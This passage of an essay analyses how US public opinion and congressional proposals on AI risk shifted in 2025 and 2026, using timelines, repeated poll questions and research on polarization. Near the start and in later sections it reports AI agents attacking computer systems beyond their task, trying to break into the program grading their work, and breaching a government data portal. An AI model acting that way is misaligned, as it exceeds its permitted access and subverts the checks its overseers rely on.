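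| October 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence | *AI 2027* (April), reports of suicides linked to chatbots (August), Yudkowsky and Soares's book (September) |
| July 2026 | Employees' statement and first FRONTIER Act | Faster AI progress, growing worry about jobs and data centres |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents (late August) |
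| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher (8 September) |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Support for Amodei's proposal from the heads of rival companies |
| November to December 2026 | Amodei's second essay, Burnham's call and the three proposals in Congress | More reports of misbehaving agents (October), elections to Congress (November) |

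A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to break into the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

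Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

### When opinion moved

Polls can date a change in opinion only if pollsters repeat the same question, because answers vary a good deal with the wording. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, found that even whether people were more worried than hopeful could differ from one survey to the next. Four questions about AI have repeated wording:

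| Question | Share of US adults who agreed, by date |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
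| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |

The first row combines polls from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and YouGov (2025). Concern about extinction was no higher in June 2025 than in November 2023, and it had dipped in between. The warnings of 2023 came before the first of these polls, so the polls don't measure their immediate effect. If the warnings raised concern, at least some of the increase had probably gone by the end of 2024.

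The six-point rise in spring 2025 was probably not due mainly to *AI 2027*, which was published that April. The rise represents about 16 million American adults, many times the number of people who visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. Part of the rise may also be chance. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is 4 × √2, or 5.7 points.

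Pessimism about daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), then stayed about the same until the end of September (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So the increase came before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. Those warnings may still have affected fear of extinction. In the later poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac didn't report an earlier figure to compare this with.

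SmarterArticles concludes that the warnings "did move the numbers". It cites a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September, in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. Eleven months earlier, 53% had told YouGov that this was somewhat or very likely. These polls can't show an increase, because someone can see a moderate risk of an event and still think it unlikely.

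Worry about jobs doesn't track fear of extinction closely either. In YouGov's polls, the share of American workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose in spring 2025. Data centres are a separate political issue. Americans opposed having one in their community by 65% to 24% in March 2026, and 72% of the opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. A politician may learn from such a fight that voters reward standing up to AI companies, even if the voters only want lower bills.

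### Why the record can't separate the causes

The ban bill, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's first essay, the president's response and the White House accord all came within four weeks. If a pollster asked the same question in August and October and found a rise of six points, that rise would combine the effects of the incident, the resignation, the essay, the politicians' statements and everything else that happened, and no one could tell from the two polls how much each contributed.

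The causes also interacted. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: the speed of AI progress since the summer and the incident with OpenAI's agents. His argument depends on both. The misaligned agents did little damage because they weren't very capable, and fast progress is alarming because the next ones may be. If neither reason would have persuaded him alone, he wouldn't have written the essay had either been missing. Each reason would then get 100% of the credit under the usual test of what would have happened without it, so the total would be 200%.

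His account is the best evidence for why one influential person changed his position, and neither of the reasons he gives is a story. But the account may be incomplete, because a chief executive may prefer to say that the facts changed rather than that his employees were unhappy. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' statement, which suggests that his own staff influenced him, and he published the essay four days after Coxon resigned.

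Dates can at least rule out some explanations. Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation didn't prompt it. Anthropic reported on 9 October that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites. The report came too late to influence the September proposals but early enough to have influenced the ones in December.

Dates are much less useful for testing Cox's claim about stories. If repeated portrayals make an idea familiar over many years, a film from 2015 could have helped prepare the public for a bill in 2026. With no limit on the delay, the claim is compatible with any timeline. Stories may also have supplied proposals that politicians took up only after an accident. For example, the limits on AI capabilities in the SAFE AI Act resemble the agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040*. But researchers had discussed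 such limits for years, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone in Congress got the idea from the scenario.

The rival theory is that frightening behaviour by AI systems changes the debate more than any message does. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues this, citing the early conduct of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and advises people who worry about AI to prepare for the next scare. One speaker in a discussion published by The Argument worried that only a crisis would make AI important to voters. Proposals multiplied after the incidents of 2026 became public, which fits this theory. Yet when Quinnipiac asked Americans that September what worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

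### Comparisons that would help

Researchers could learn more about when views changed by asking the same poll questions every week. A jump between 7 and 11 September 2026 would suggest that Coxon and Hubinger had an influence, while a jump in the last week of August would suggest that the investigation of OpenAI's agents did. The questions would have to cover both perceived norms and attitudes, and none of the repeated questions above covers both.

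Comparing countries would help separate causes that coincided in the United States. British people heard the same warnings but have a different government and different local disputes. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising concern there after the September warnings, so American politics probably doesn't fully explain the growing worry. Australia would be a good place to test the effect of local incidents. According to Information Age (November 2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't find out until September. If local incidents matter more than warnings from California, Australian opinion should have moved further that autumn than opinion in, say, Canada.

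Groups within a country also differ in how much they encounter AI. In one YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But people choose whether to use AI, and those who follow AI news closely may both use it more and worry more. Measuring each group before and after an event would be more useful. If concern rose by 12 points among people who had heard about a film and by 4 points among people who hadn't, the film might account for the 8-point difference, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A studio could make that assumption safer by advertising its film in randomly chosen cities.

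### Fear and action

In the October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, 63% also thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a march in London that PauseAI called the largest protest ever held about AI safety. Few policies followed, and that September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senators told Stanciuc that they didn't expect the Senate's AI bills to advance either (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

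One possible explanation is that people answer pollsters without having thought much about the question. The same survey found that 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 500 years could also call that outcome likely without feeling any urgency. SmarterArticles also notes that Gallup's list of 16 national worries in March 2026 didn't include AI. That is weak evidence of indifference, because people couldn't choose a worry that wasn't on the list.

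A lack of public support is unlikely to explain why the range was narrower in 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for regulating AI in a nationally representative 2023 survey, which asked about slowing development and banning some advanced systems. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If most voters already favoured strict rules in 2023, the later change in Congress may have come mainly from a change in what politicians thought was safe to propose.

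Support for stopping is weaker than support for rules. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In the Politico poll, however, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted to carry on. The answer depends on the options offered, as it did in the AI Policy Institute's polls.

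Organised interests matter too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* lists a stalled bill in London, a weakened AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and observes that the public has not been the organised side. This would explain why data centres, which have planning meetings that people can attend, have produced more local resistance than superintelligence has.

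The gap narrowed somewhat in late 2026, mainly through the executive branch. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Yet the president rejected the main argument for stricter measures. He had said in September that he had no concerns about extinction, and he later called such fears a hoax.

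### How one party can claim an idea

A policy can enter the range of debate and then become politically safe for only one party to support. In *How new issues become polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this with a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and four case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that legislators were often flexible at first. Neither party was closely identified with the issue, and both tended to defer to nonpartisan experts. Legislators could also use "subsystem shopping", the researchers' term for steering a bill towards the policy area, with its own committees and interest groups, where it will cause the least controversy.

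The researchers identify four things that can turn such an issue partisan:

- **Competing definitions of the problem.** One party might see AI mainly as a danger to workers and the other as a race with China.
- **Policy tools.** Members of both parties may accept a study or a reporting rule but split over licences and lawsuits.
- **Who takes part.** Lobbyists became better coordinated as the stakes grew.
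- **Where the issue sits.** A bill about AI in elections or policing inherits the parties' existing quarrels on those subjects.

The parties had fewer opportunities to cooperate as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. This is awkward for campaigners who want strict rules, because the measures that would restrain superintelligence most are also the most likely to divide the parties.

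Congress shows signs of the same process. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors. By December, Trahan had a stricter version that no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, had not signed on to it, but the two were still talking.

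The partisan division isn't complete. In September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal together pressed for a vote on their AI bill. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) treated this as an exception to the usual politics. John Kennedy, who proposed the "kill switch" bill, is also a Republican.

Voters also began to divide by party. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In data from that October, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern. But in March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but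 concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious.

Those surveys used different questions, so the clearest evidence comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Trump's dismissals that month may have widened the gap, but the March figures suggest that the parties had already started to diverge. A Republican who backs the SAFE AI Act in 2027 will have to defend a bill written mostly by Democrats to conservative voters who are no more worried about extinction than they were in 2023.
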